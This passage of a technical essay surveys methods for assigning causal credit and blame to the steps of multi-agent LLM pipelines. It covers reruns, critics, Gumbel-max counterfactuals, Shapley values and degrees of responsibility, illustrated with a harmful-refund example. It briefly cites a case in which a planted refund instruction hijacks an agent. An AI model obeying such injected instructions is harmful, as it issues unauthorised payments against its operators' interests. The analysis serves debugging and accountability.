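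The usual alternative to rerunning is a critic, a model trained to predict how good a message is. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on a pair of agents, one that plans a solution to a mathematics problem and one that carries it out. Both methods ranked four possible plans for each problem, and the researchers checked the rankings against a separate set of 16 reruns per plan. The separate set matters because testing a method against its own estimates can show only that the method is self-consistent, a point Chen and colleagues attribute to *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026).

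C3 used four reruns per plan, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. The critic, trained on the same kind of reruns from other problems, reached 0.29. Two independent sets of 16 reruns had a correlation of 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest correlation possible in this test. The critic still scored lower than C3 when trained on up to four times as much data. However, it was a small language model, and a stronger one might do better. Once trained, the critic needs no reruns.

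Being right on average does not make a single estimate precise. With n alternatives and c reruns of each, and an outcome variance of σ² for each message, the variance of one credit estimate is

σ²/c + σ²/((n − 1)c)

The first term comes from the message's own average and the second from the average of the others. The formula does not include the number of agents. For an outcome close to a coin toss, σ² is 0.25, so four alternatives with four reruns each give a variance of 0.083 and a typical error of 0.29. That error is tolerable in training, which averages over thousands of steps, but too large for judging one step of one run.

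Long pipelines make this worse. Chen and colleagues split the reruns of each alternative into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives alike. For the opening step, the correlation between the halves was 0.64 in the two-agent pipeline, 0.15 in a chain of five agents, and 0.01 in a chain of ten. It fell mainly because the alternatives became harder to tell apart, which the formula does not account for. The first of the ten agents only restates the problem, and one restatement is about as good as another. Under Chen and colleagues' model of this correlation, ranking those restatements as reliably as the two-agent plans would take roughly 200 reruns of each instead of four.

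### Fresh luck and the run's own luck

All of these reruns use new random draws, which is right for deciding what to fix. But determining whether the flawed plan caused this particular refund requires knowing what would have happened with a sound plan and the same random draws as in the original run.

| What stays as it was in the run | Chance of harm with a sound plan |
|---|---|
| no luck after the plan | 5% |
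| the checker's miss | 10% |
| the luck of every step | between 0 and 12.5% |

The last row contains a range because different equations for the acting step fit the same data. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) works out what data can and cannot determine in such cases. It defines the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a cause, given that both happened. This is the but-for test expressed as a probability, and it is 100% for the harmful action and the checker's miss.

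For the plan, imagine 1,000 equally likely values of the acting step's noise. After a flawed plan, 800 of them produce a harmful action. After a sound plan, 100 do. The action in this run was harmful, so the run's noise is one of the 800. What matters is how many of the 100 are also among the 800:

- If all of them are, the action would still have been harmful in 100 cases out of 800, or 12.5%.
- If none of them are, it would never have been. This is possible because 200 values lie outside the 800, which leaves enough room for all 100.

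With the check still missed, harm follows whenever the action is harmful. The probability that the flawed plan was necessary for the harm is therefore between 87.5% and 100%. Tian and Pearl's general result, for a cause x that makes an outcome y more likely and shares no common cause with it, is

[P(y | x) − P(y | not x)] / P(y | x) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min[P(y | x), 1 − P(y | not x)] / P(y | x)

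If x is the flawed plan and y is the harmful action, the limits are (0.8 − 0.1)/0.8 = 87.5% and 0.8/0.8 = 100%. The range is the same if y is the harm itself, since (0.40 − 0.05)/0.40 is also 87.5%.

Tian and Pearl prove that these limits are the tightest possible without further assumptions, so more runs of the same kind would not narrow the range. The range can be much wider than it is here, and the upper limit can be below 100%. For example, if sound plans led to harmful actions 40% of the time, at least 200 of those 400 noise values would have to be among the 800, and the probability of necessity would lie between 50% and 75%.

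If a flawed plan never prevents a harmful action that a sound plan would have led to, the probability of necessity is exactly the lower limit, 87.5%, rather than a range. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. In medicine, it means that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone. The lower limit equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, here 40%/5% = 8. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding someone responsible for a disease. A relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability of necessity above 50%, as long as nothing else causes both the exposure and the disease.

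Such a common cause would change the limit. Suppose confusing messages lead to errors by both the planner and the acting step, so that replacing the flawed plans with sound ones would leave harm in 15% of those runs instead of 5%. The lower limit for the flawed plan then falls from 87.5% to 1 − 0.15/0.40 = 62.5%. Ordinary records would not reveal this, but rerunning the pipeline with sound plans on the messages that had produced flawed ones would.

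### Gumbel-max sampling

Monotonicity works for two outcomes, but a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from many thousands. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four outcomes, whose probabilities are 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% under one action and 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% under another. The first action was taken and the second outcome occurred. A simple way to draw an outcome is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are the outcomes' probabilities and see where a random number falls. If the segments are in numerical order, the random number that produced the second outcome gives the third under the other action, but if the third and fourth segments are swapped, it gives the fourth.

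Both orders fit all possible data. But the switch to the third outcome seems wrong, because the other action made that outcome less likely and left the one that occurred equally likely. Oberst and Sontag therefore propose counterfactual stability, which allows the result to switch from one outcome to another only if the new outcome's probability has risen relative to the old one's. With two outcomes, this condition implies monotonicity.

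Gumbel-max sampling satisfies the condition. For each option i, the computer draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and converts it to gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), which follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. It then chooses the option with the largest value of

log pᵢ + gᵢ

where pᵢ is the option's probability. This selects every option exactly as often as it should. To find out what would have happened in a different context, one keeps the gᵢ and changes only the probabilities.

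For the acting step, let d be the g of the harmful action minus the g of the harmless one. After a flawed plan, the action is harmful if d is above log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, which happens 80% of the time. After a sound plan, d must be above log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, which happens 10% of the time. Every value above 2.20 is also above −1.39, so 0.1/0.8 = 12.5% of the harmful actions that follow a flawed plan would also have been harmful after a sound one. Gumbel-max sampling therefore gives one end of Tian and Pearl's range. If the model writes its action token by token and "harmful" covers many messages, the answer may fall elsewhere in the range.

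No data can show that a step works this way. But engineers who build the sampler themselves know its equation and can record the noise, so the single-run question has a definite answer for that pipeline. The answer could differ for another sampler with the same probabilities, which is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks that such an implementation detail should not affect responsibility.

If nobody recorded the noise, one can draw many sets of Gumbel values, keep those that reproduce the observed choices, and see what outcome each implies. Oberst and Sontag did this for 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, to estimate how they would have fared under a treatment policy learned from the patients' records. 10% of the patients had died but, according to the method, would probably have lived under the learned policy. The learned policy was actually worse than the original one. The records omitted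 blood sugar, so the model of the patients wrongly predicted a quick recovery when treatment stopped. Reusing the same noise does not correct errors in the model of the environment.

### Reusing the same luck

Shah considered sharing random numbers between the original run and the rerun, but left it for later because it is hard to do once the texts diverge. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, describe a way to do it. Their method, TWICE, is for agents that answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The search engine and the grading are deterministic, so the sampling noise is the only source of luck. TWICE works as follows:

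1. The agent answers a question using Gumbel-max sampling. The noise for each token depends on the turn, the line within the turn and the position within the line.
2. At a chosen turn, the agent draws an alternative decision, such as a different search query, using fresh noise.
3. The agent continues to a final answer, using the original noise on all later turns.
4. The credit of the original decision is the original outcome minus the outcome of this "twin" run.

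Tying the noise to turns and lines deals with Shah's problem. With a single stream of random numbers for the whole text, one extra token in a query would shift the noise for everything after it.

A single twin answers the single-run question for one alternative: would this run have succeeded with that query and the same later luck? Surio and colleagues mainly want the average effect, for use in training. Reusing the noise leaves this average unchanged, because each run taken alone is still an ordinary sample from the policy. What it reduces is the variance. If U is the original outcome and U′ the twin's, then

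Var(U − U′) = Var(U) + Var(U′) − 2 Cov(U, U′) = (1 − ρ) × (variance with independent luck)

where ρ measures how strongly the two outcomes move together. Its average in Surio and colleagues' main experiment was 0.57, so shared luck removed more than half of the variance. With a single stream of noise, ρ was only 0.29.

Suppose one run of the refund pipeline has a flawed plan and another has a sound one. With independent luck, 3% of such pairs give the misleading result that only the sound plan led to harm (0.6 × 0.05). With shared luck and the original equations, no pair does, because any luck that produces harm after a sound plan also produces it after a flawed one. Avoiding these misleading results lowers the variance from 0.2875 to 0.2275, so ρ is 0.21. The gain is modest because the plan has a large effect. When a decision has little effect, both runs usually end the same way, and ρ is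 higher. Surio and colleagues measured a ρ of 0.72 for decisions with a true effect below 0.05, and 0.21 for those with an effect above 0.4.

One test of credit accuracy estimated the true effects of 1,036 decisions, using 128 reruns for each. Among decisions that made a real difference, a method that compares the original run with one rerun using fresh randomness assigned credit with the wrong sign in 21.7% of cases, compared with 6.9% for TWICE. The two methods also choose which decisions to test differently, but this explains little of the gap. When fresh randomness was combined with TWICE's way of choosing decisions, the wrong-sign rate was still 20.4%.

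Using twins reduces wrong signs by more than it adds right ones, because twins often tie with the original run and a tie gives no credit in either direction. In a simulated search task where Surio and colleagues could calculate the true effects, they settled ties by a coin toss. One pair of runs then gave the right sign 56% of the time with shared luck and 57% with fresh luck. With 16 pairs, the figures were 89% and 76%. Estimating a decision's average effect therefore still takes many pairs, though fewer than with fresh luck.

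### Servers, side effects and cost

A rerun with identical inputs and random numbers can still come out differently. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result, and on a shared server that order depends on which other requests the server is processing. This can change a token's probability slightly, which can lead the model to pick a different token and change everything after it. Gonuguntla restarted two models from a saved point with randomness turned off. One departed from its original actions in more than 90% of reruns, and the other did so in about half.

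*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how this affects estimates of credit. On school mathematics problems, the experiment forced a different token at points where the model had been nearly undecided, then compared the final answers. Two identical batches of reruns, sent one after the other with the same random numbers, gave credit with different signs in 9–23% of cases, counting a change to or from zero as a difference. Most reruns, including C3's, restore a model by feeding the earlier text back in. Doing this instead of resuming from the model's stored internal state raised the rate of sign differences by another 14 to 28 percentage points.

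The disagreements disappeared when Matteson used software that always adds numbers in the same order. Without that software, most of them were changes to or from zero rather than reversals, and the errors roughly cancelled out on average. They therefore have little effect on a method like C3, which averages many reruns with fresh random sampling, but they matter more when an investigator picks out individual steps. When Matteson selected the tokens with the largest effects under each of the two ways of restoring the model, only 34–90% of the tokens selected under either were selected under both.

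Shared luck is easier to disrupt. Surio and colleagues prove that noise from servers or tools cannot bias TWICE's average credit, only increase its variance. When they replaced each search result with probability 0.3 in one test, ρ fell from 0.57 to 0.36. Even with an unbiased average, noise can mislead someone who asks about one run. If the server's rounding changes a token in the twin, the twin may fail for a reason unrelated to the decision being tested.

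Tools that change the outside world are a harder obstacle. A rerun must not send real money or real emails, so Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools, and Surio and colleagues' method needs either replayable tools or stored replies. Stored replies cover only requests the agent has already made. If a new plan leads to a new payment request, the rerun's accuracy depends on how closely the imitation payment system's reply matches what the real one would have returned.

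Then there is the cost. Estimating a chance near 50% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 reruns. A 50-step pipeline would need more than 19,000 to test every step, and reruns from early steps are nearly as long as the original run. In Surio and colleagues' experiments, TWICE used 1.7 times as many generated tokens as standard training, even though it tested only some of the decisions and usually reran each of them once. It tests a decision with a probability proportional to

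√(predicted chance that the outcome changes / cost of the rerun)

This rule favours late steps, which take little compute to rerun, and questions that the agent answers correctly only some of the time. An investigator with a limited budget could choose steps this way, but would have to give extra weight to results from the steps that the rule rarely tests, as TWICE does. When Surio and colleagues left out these weights, the trained agents answered fewer questions correctly.

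## Dividing responsibility among steps

The refund run where all three steps went wrong has two or three but-for causes. A developer who has time to repair only one step needs to know how much each step contributed, and a training method that divides one reward among the steps requires the same information. Several measures of contribution exist, but they rank the three steps differently.

### Degree of responsibility

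Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the idea that a cause matters less when the outcome would have survived many other changes. They define an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. An event that is not an actual cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one more switch changed the winner, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 5–4, N is zero and each of the five winning voters has degree 1. (The calculation uses the 2001 Halpern-Pearl definition, which allows contingencies in which people vote differently from how they actually did.)

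When either of two checkers can approve a refund and both approve a bad one, each approval has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If both had to approve, each would have degree 1. The measure is therefore useful for finding redundancy. Chockler and Halpern note that a component with degree 1 is critical, whereas a degree of 1/3 means the system can survive two simultaneous failures. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, describes exact calculation as intractable for all but very small systems, though searching for only the most responsible causes can be manageable.

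The measure hardly distinguishes between the steps in the refund run. The action and the check each have degree 1. The plan also has degree 1 if a sound plan would have prevented the harm, which is at least 87.5% likely, and degree 0 otherwise.

Degrees of responsibility are not shares of a total. The five winning voters' degrees, for example, add up to 5. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also note that a winning voter has degree 1 in both a 1–0 vote and a 100–99 vote, although the voter in the second case could fairly say that 99 others voted the same way.

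They propose giving each variable a weight to allow for causes of different sizes. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but by their own definition each person's degree is 1, since removing either load would have saved the porch. Weights don't change that result. If each load would have been enough alone, weights would change the degrees from 1/2 each to 0.9 for the person who dumped 900 pounds and 0.1 for the other.

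The degree of responsibility can also depend on which contingencies one accepts. Suppose the acting step orders payment of a bad refund that a nightly script would otherwise have paid. If we may hold fixed the fact that the script paid nothing, even when we imagine the acting step not ordering payment, the acting step has degree 1. If we reject that contingency as too abnormal, we must first suppose that the script was switched off, and the degree falls to 1/2.

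### An agent that would have tried again

An agent may act several times in one run. For each actual cause and its contingency, the version of this measure for agents divides the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency. The agent's degree of responsibility is the highest of these ratios.

Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) noticed that an agent can lower its degree of responsibility by being more willing to do harm. Suppose the assassin has two chances to poison the victim's water and uses the first. If the assassin would not have used the second chance, the first dose is a cause without any contingency, and the degree is 1. If the assassin would have used it, the first dose is a cause only under a contingency in which the assassin holds back at the second chance, and the degree falls to 1/2. By the same rule, an acting step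 that retries every blocked refund would be less responsible for a bad refund than one that tries once.

Their extension leaves the agent's own actions out of the contingency count, so the assassin has degree 1 in both cases. It also replaces the highest value with a weighted average over all pairs of a cause and a way of preventing the outcome:

degree = Σ b_c × (m_c / k_c) ÷ Σ b_c

Here m_c is the number of the agent's actions in cause c, k_c is the number of actions in the cause and the contingency, excluding the agent's own contingency actions, and b_c is the weight. Unlike the highest value, the average depends on how many causes an agent takes part in.

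But someone has to choose the weights. They can count each cause once, count every alternative action and contingency separately, or give more weight to changes that would have improved the result more. In one of the Goofspiel games, this choice changed which agent got the larger share of responsibility.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides a fixed total. For a pipeline, the total is the difference between the chance of harm when every step is redrawn and the chance when every step is held at its actual value. In the refund run, these are 12% and 100%, so there is 0.88 to divide. The calculation also needs the chance of harm with some steps held and the others redrawn:

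| Steps held at their actual values | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| none | 12% |
| plan | 40% |
| action | 50% |
| check | 24% |
| plan and action | 50% |
| plan and check | 80% |
| action and check | 100% |
| all three | 100% |

Holding the check means the checker lets every action through. If only the check is held, harm therefore occurs in every run with a harmful action, which is 24% of runs.

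Now hold the steps one after another and record how much each adds to the chance of harm. There are six possible orders, and the Shapley value of a step is its average addition:

| Order | Plan adds | Action adds | Check adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| plan, action, check | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| plan, check, action | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| action, plan, check | 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| action, check, plan | 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
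| check, plan, action | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| check, action, plan | 0 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| **average** | **0.187** | **0.337** | **0.357** |

The averages add up to 0.88, apart from rounding. This is one of several properties that make the Shapley value attractive. A step that never changes the chance of harm gets zero, so an irrelevant greeting at the start of the pipeline would get nothing. Two steps that add the same amount in every context get equal values. The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total that has all these properties and also satisfies additivity, which means that a step's value for the sum of two outcomes is the sum of its values for each outcome.

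Shapley values also distinguish the two voters with degree 1. If we compare each winning voter's actual vote with a vote for the other side, the voter in the 1–0 election gets a value of 1, and each voter on the winning side of the 100–99 election gets 1/100.

A step that makes harm less likely can have a negative value. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) objects to treating every message after an agent's first error as faulty, because later agents may be trying to repair the damage. Suppose the checker had blocked the harmful action. The chance of harm would then fall from 12% with no steps held to zero with all steps held, and the Shapley values would be 0.093 for the plan, 0.143 for the action and −0.357 for the check. The check gets credit for preventing harm, while the plan and the action still get blame for making it more likely.

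### Steps that fail only together

Shapley values are most helpful when a failure needs two mistakes. Shah tested Causal Agent Replay on a simulated three-step pipeline in which the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, each with probability 0.3. The total responsibility to divide is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The tool's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about zero for the third, compared with exact values of 0.455, 0.455 and 0.

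Testing one step at a time gives no such division. If the other step stays wrong, keeping either step's mistake in place raises the chance of a bad outcome from 0.3 to 1, so the two steps' effects add up to 1.4. If the other step is redrawn, keeping the mistake raises the chance only from 0.09 to 0.3, and the effects add up to 0.42. Each step's Shapley value is the average of its effects in these two cases, 0.70 and 0.21.

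The test confirms that the tool calculates Shapley values correctly in a case simple enough to work out by hand, but it cannot show that the Shapley value is the right measure of responsibility.

### Why the plan can rank first or last

In the refund run, three ways of giving credit put the steps in three different orders:

| Method | Plan | Action | Check | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drop in harm when the step and all later ones are redrawn | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.98 |
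| rise in the chance of harm as each step happens | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Shapley value | 0.187 | 0.337 | 0.357 | 0.88 |

The drops add up to more than twice the total because each one includes the effect of redrawing all later steps. Subtracting each drop from the one before it removes this overlap and gives the second row.

The plan falls to last place under the Shapley value for a different reason. It affects harm only by changing the action, so it adds nothing once the action is held fixed. The action comes before the plan in three of the six orders, and the plan gets zero in those orders, however strongly it influenced the action in the actual run.

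This result depends on what it means to hold a step fixed. So far, holding the action fixed has meant keeping the harmful action itself, even when the new plan is sound. We could instead keep the acting step's random draw and recompute the action from that draw and the new plan. Under the original equations, holding only this draw fixed gives a 15% chance of harm instead of 50%, because most of the draws that led to a harmful action after the flawed plan would have led to a harmless one after a sound plan. The Shapley values become 0.478 for the plan, 0.103 for the action and 0.298 for the check.

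The plan now ranks first, although the run and the total are the same. The alternative equation for the acting step gives 0.52, 0.07 and 0.29, so the order is the same under both equations, but the exact numbers differ. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) use the noise terms in a related way for their simulated hospital. They divide the part of an effect that passes through the patient's condition by measuring how much knowing the noise at each moment would reduce the uncertainty about that part.

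Holding the action fixed treats it as a contribution in its own right, while holding the noise fixed treats the action mostly as a response to the plan. Holding the noise fixed is better for deciding whether the acting step did anything unusual given the plan it received, but it is harder to apply to a real pipeline because an investigator needs to record the noise or assume an equation for it.

### Keeping to the causal order

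One can also keep the actual actions fixed but drop the orders in which an effect comes before its cause. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye and colleagues, 2019) introduced this idea for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. Each order gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

value of step i = Σ (weight of the order) × (what step i adds in that order)

Weighting all orders of the steps equally gives the ordinary Shapley value, as *Beyond Shapley* (2026) notes. To respect causation, we can give weight only to orders in which every cause comes before its effects. For plan, action and check, only one such order exists, and it gives them values of 0.28, 0.10 and 0.50. Crediting each step by its change in probability therefore gives a Shapley value restricted to the causal order.

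This restriction is most justified when one step merely carries out another. In Shah's example of the planted refund instruction, holding fixed either the agent's decision or the resulting tool call makes the refund certain, so ordinary Shapley values split the credit equally between them. With the restriction to causal order, the decision gets all the credit.

The restriction also makes the calculation easier. An investigator needs only the chance of harm before the first step and after every step, which ordinary reruns provide. A 20-step pipeline requires 21 of these probabilities, while the full Shapley value requires more than a million, one for each combination of held and redrawn steps. Many of those combinations are also unnatural because they keep an old action after a new plan it doesn't fit.

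The drawback is that steps that matter equally can get unequal credit. In Shah's test with two jointly necessary mistakes, the first step would get 0.21 and the second 0.70, because the second mistake completed the failure. In the refund run, no harm was possible without the action, but the action gets only 0.10 because the flawed plan had already made harm likely.

*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) treats the choice of weights as a choice between root causes and immediate causes. Reversing the order in the refund run gives 0.12 to the check, 0.76 to the action and nothing to the plan. When some steps have no known order, such as two checkers working in parallel, the software described in *shapr* (2025) lets the user group them.

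*cc-Shapley* (2026) finds that causal-order values behave inconsistently when a model predicts a cause from its effects and an intermediate variable lies between them. This problem matters less in pipelines, where the outcome to be explained comes after the steps.

### Deleting steps and saving reruns

Some methods calculate Shapley values by deleting steps instead of redrawing them. *SkillShapley* (2026) does this for the steps in agents' skills, which are reusable sets of instructions. On its benchmark, removing the steps with the highest Shapley values had a stronger effect than removing those that the comparison methods ranked highest. But the paper warns that in a closely connected sequence of steps, removing one may make the whole pipeline fail. A large value may then show only that the pipeline needs the step to run.

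The refund pipeline shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a refund can go out only if all three steps are present. The chance of harm is zero for every incomplete set of steps and 100% for the complete set, so each step gets 1/3. The steps would get the same values whether the plan was flawed or sound, as long as the run ended in harm.

*HiveMind* (2025) calculates how much each agent in a workflow contributes in order to decide how to improve the agents' prompts. To save computation, it uses the graph of which agents pass information to which others to find sets of agents that cannot produce an output, and gives those sets a value of zero without running them. The resulting Shapley values are still exact, but they measure contributions relative to deleting agents from the workflow.

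Shah reduces the computation by sampling orders at random and pairing each one with its reverse. The tool reruns the pipeline whenever the same set of held steps recurs, because reusing the earlier result would make the estimates look more certain than they are. SkillShapley and HiveMind reuse results. This does not bias the estimated values, but any error bars must account for the same random results entering the calculation several times.

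*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids reruns. It turns a single trace into a graph of which pieces of text support which others, and uses the graph to divide credit. The method assumes that a language model can identify each link by reading the trace. The paper proves that its values match ordinary Shapley values under standard conditions, but the proof does not rule out errors caused by wrong links in the graph.

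### A graded test for actual causes

The Halpern-Pearl definition counts an event as a cause if the outcome depends on it under at least one suitable contingency. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* replaces this test with an average. Its measure, probabilistic causal impact, repeatedly picks some facts of the run at random and holds them at their actual values. Each time, it checks whether the outcome still happens with the candidate cause unchanged, and whether it disappears when the candidate is changed. In its simplest form, the score is the share of draws that pass both checks.

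The paper tests the measure on a well-known puzzle. A desert traveller has two enemies. One poisons the water in the traveller's canteen, and the other, unaware of this, empties the canteen with a gunshot. If the traveller drinks before the shot, the poison is fatal, and otherwise the traveller dies of thirst. Either attack alone would have been enough to kill. When the traveller dies of poison, the poisoner scores 1/3 and the shooter scores 5/24 (about 0.21).

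The poisoner's score depends on whether the measure holds two facts fixed, that the poison took effect and that thirst did not. It holds neither fact fixed with probability 1/3, each one alone with probability 1/6, and both with probability 1/3. If it holds only the fact about thirst fixed, removing the poison always saves the traveller. If it holds neither fixed, removing the poison saves the traveller half the time, because the model redraws the shooter's action. If it holds the poison's effect fixed, with or without the fact about thirst, removing the poison changes nothing. The score is therefore 1/6 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

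The ranking is right, but the sizes of the scores are harder to interpret. In a second version, the poison is fatal only 10% of the time. When it does kill, the poisoner scores 5/24 instead of 1/3, and the shooter scores 7/48. The paper presents the poisoner's lower score as appropriate for a less reliable cause.

However, the calculation does not use the 10%, because evidence from the run already shows that this dose was fatal. The poisoner's score falls because the new model contains one more fact to hold fixed, which changes the weights: 1/12 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/24. Adding the same fact to the first version, where the poison always kills, would lower the score just as much. In a pipeline, recording one more intermediate result could therefore change a step's score even if nothing else changed.

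Small positive scores also need care, because a score above zero does not by itself identify a cause. When thirst was the cause of death in the second version, the shooter scores 1/2 and the poisoner 1/8. The paper explains that the 1/8 comes from simulated cases in which the shooter did not act, and does not indicate any responsibility for the death. The measure is still useful for ranking candidates in models too large for an exact search.

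### Whether causation comes in degrees

All these methods assume that one cause can contribute more than another. Sartorio argues in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* that this is an illusion. Suppose a cook makes a dish with black beans and cilantro. Any other beans would have worked, but no other herb would have. The beans were the larger ingredient and came closer to being sufficient for the dish, while the cilantro was a small but necessary ingredient. If contributions had degrees, either one ingredient contributed more overall or both contributed equally, but there is no principle for weighing sufficiency against necessity. Sartorio concludes that it makes no sense to ask which contributed more. On this view, being a cause means joining with other causes to bring about an outcome, and there is no further quantity to measure.

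The same conflict appears in the refund run, where the check ranks last by closeness to sufficiency and first by closeness to necessity. Closeness to sufficiency is measured by holding one step fixed and redrawing the other two. Holding the action fixed adds 0.38 to the chance of harm, compared with 0.28 for the plan and 0.12 for the check. Closeness to necessity is measured by redrawing one step and holding the other two fixed. Redrawing the check lowers the chance of harm by 0.50, redrawing the action lowers it by 0.20, and redrawing the plan doesn't change it. The Shapley value gives a third of the weight to each of these measures and a third to the cases in between, but nothing about the pipeline makes those the correct weights.

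The philosopher Alex Kaiserman also denies that causation has degrees, but allows that contributions do. On his view, causes produce an outcome collectively, much as a group of people surrounds a tree. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did, though she may have contributed more to surrounding it. Shapley values fit this view because they start with a joint result and then divide it. However, Kaiserman's view does not answer Sartorio's argument, which is also about contributions.

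In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) defend the idea that causation comes in degrees by citing how people reason. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, some participants were completely confident that something was a weak cause, so their ratings did not just reflect doubt. In team contests where one high score was enough for the team to succeed, people gave each successful member a lower rating when several had succeeded. Chockler and Halpern's measure closely predicted such ratings.

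Other results fit less well. If winning a prize requires both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as more of a cause. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives both a degree of 1. Shapley values match people's ranking, with 0.625 for the six and 0.292 for the heads. But when either event alone would have been enough and both occur, people rate the more probable one as more of a cause, while both measures give the two events equal scores.

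These experiments show that people make graded judgments consistently, but not that the judgments track a single quantity, and Illari and colleagues don't claim that they do. They accept that different measures can conflict, but argue that degrees are still useful because scientists often have to decide which of dozens of causes to study or change. They agree with Sartorio that degrees of causation cannot settle degrees of moral responsibility, and cite Sara Bernstein's doubts that a theory of causation could supply the differences that moral responsibility requires.

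This defence works well for someone repairing a pipeline. The check's 0.50 is how much redrawing the check would have lowered the chance of harm, whether or not causation has degrees. Sartorio's objection matters more when the shares have consequences. Suppose three suppliers each provided one step and agreed to split the cost of the bad refund in proportion to causal contribution. The planner's supplier would pay 21% under ordinary Shapley values, 32% under the causal order, and 54% if the calculation held each step's luck fixed under the original equations. The suppliers would have to agree on a method in advance, because the facts of the run give no reason to prefer any one of these figures.

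## Steps that are correlated because one model produces them

All the shares of responsibility for the bad refund depend on the assumption that a flawed plan makes a harmful action more likely. The logs are not enough to confirm this, because a second version of the pipeline produces the same logs even though its plans have no effect on its actions.

In the second version, one request in five is ambiguous. On an ambiguous request, the model always writes a flawed plan and then acts harmfully 80% of the time, whatever the plan says. On every other request, the plan is sound and the action is harmful 10% of the time. With M = 1 for an ambiguous request and U_M for its noise term, the new equations are:

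- M = 1 if U_M < 0.2, otherwise 0
- P = M
- A = 1 if U_A < 0.1 + 0.7 × M, otherwise 0

The checker works as before, so every combination of plan, action and check is exactly as common as in the first version. The difference appears only when someone intervenes:

| Chance of harm | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| in logged runs with a flawed plan | 40% | 40% |
| in logged runs with a sound plan | 5% | 5% |
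| if an engineer imposes a sound plan on every run | 5% | 12% |
| if an engineer imposes a flawed plan on every run | 40% | 12% |

In the second version, the chance of harm is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 12% under any plan. Like the falling barometer, the flawed plan predicts harm without causing it, because ambiguous requests make both the flawed plan and the harmful action more likely. Better plans would not reduce the chance of harm, but it would fall to 5% if customers clarified every ambiguous request before the pipeline started.

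The probability that the flawed plan was necessary for the harm in the single run also differs between the two versions. It is at least 87.5% in the first and zero in the second, because the second version's equation for the action does not include the plan.

### What logs leave open

Suppose the company had recorded which requests were ambiguous. The records would show that flawed plans occur only on those requests, but not whether the request or the plan leads to the harmful action, because no ambiguous request comes with a sound plan. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to the steps of language models, gives two conditions for comparing actions in logs. Both apply to runs that start from the same state. The first is that the choice of action must be unrelated to how well each action would have turned out. The second, which fails here, is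 that each action must have some chance of occurring.

If the state is hidden, it may not even be possible to tell from logs whether an action helps or hurts. In an example based on Zhang's proof, a database is in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and the log does not record which. An agent uses tool 0 in state 0 and tool 1 in state 1, and always succeeds. If tool 1 works in both states and tool 0 works only in state 0, always using tool 1 would succeed 50 percentage points more often than always using tool 0. If instead tool 0 works in both states and tool 1 works only in state 1, always using tool 0 would succeed 50 points more often. The logs are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can determine which tool is better.

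Rerunning the pipeline distinguishes the two versions. If an investigator resamples the plan for the refund run but keeps the customer's message, harm follows in 12% of reruns in the first version and 40% in the second, where the message is still ambiguous. Resampling only the action gives 40% in both. In the second version, the plan therefore doesn't change the chance of harm and bears no responsibility for the harm. Resampling alone can't show what a sound plan would do for an ambiguous request, because this planner never writes a sound plan for such requests, so an engineer has to insert one by hand.

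### Context, input and weights

Steps in a pipeline can be correlated because a later step reads what an earlier one wrote, or because both respond to the same input. In most pipelines the same model also writes both steps, which people often cite as another source of correlation, but shared weights affect the steps differently from a shared message.

Within one deployment the weights never change, so they cannot make the outputs of two steps vary together. Once the text that each step reads is fixed, only the random draw at each step can vary, and ordinary sampling makes those draws independently. Shared weights produce a correlation only in comparisons across several models or training runs.

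For example, a company might pool equal numbers of logs from two releases of its model. The old release writes flawed plans in 40% of runs and takes harmful actions in 40%, while the new release does each in 10%. Within each release, the plan does not affect the action. Yet in the pooled logs, a harmful action follows 34% of flawed plans and only 22% of sound ones, because flawed plans are more likely to come from the old release, which also takes more harmful actions. Analyzing each release separately removes the difference.

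The model's weights determine which inputs cause errors. In the second version, an ambiguous request leads to errors in both steps because the same model misreads it twice. If a different model took the action, the same request might lead to a flawed plan but a harmless action.

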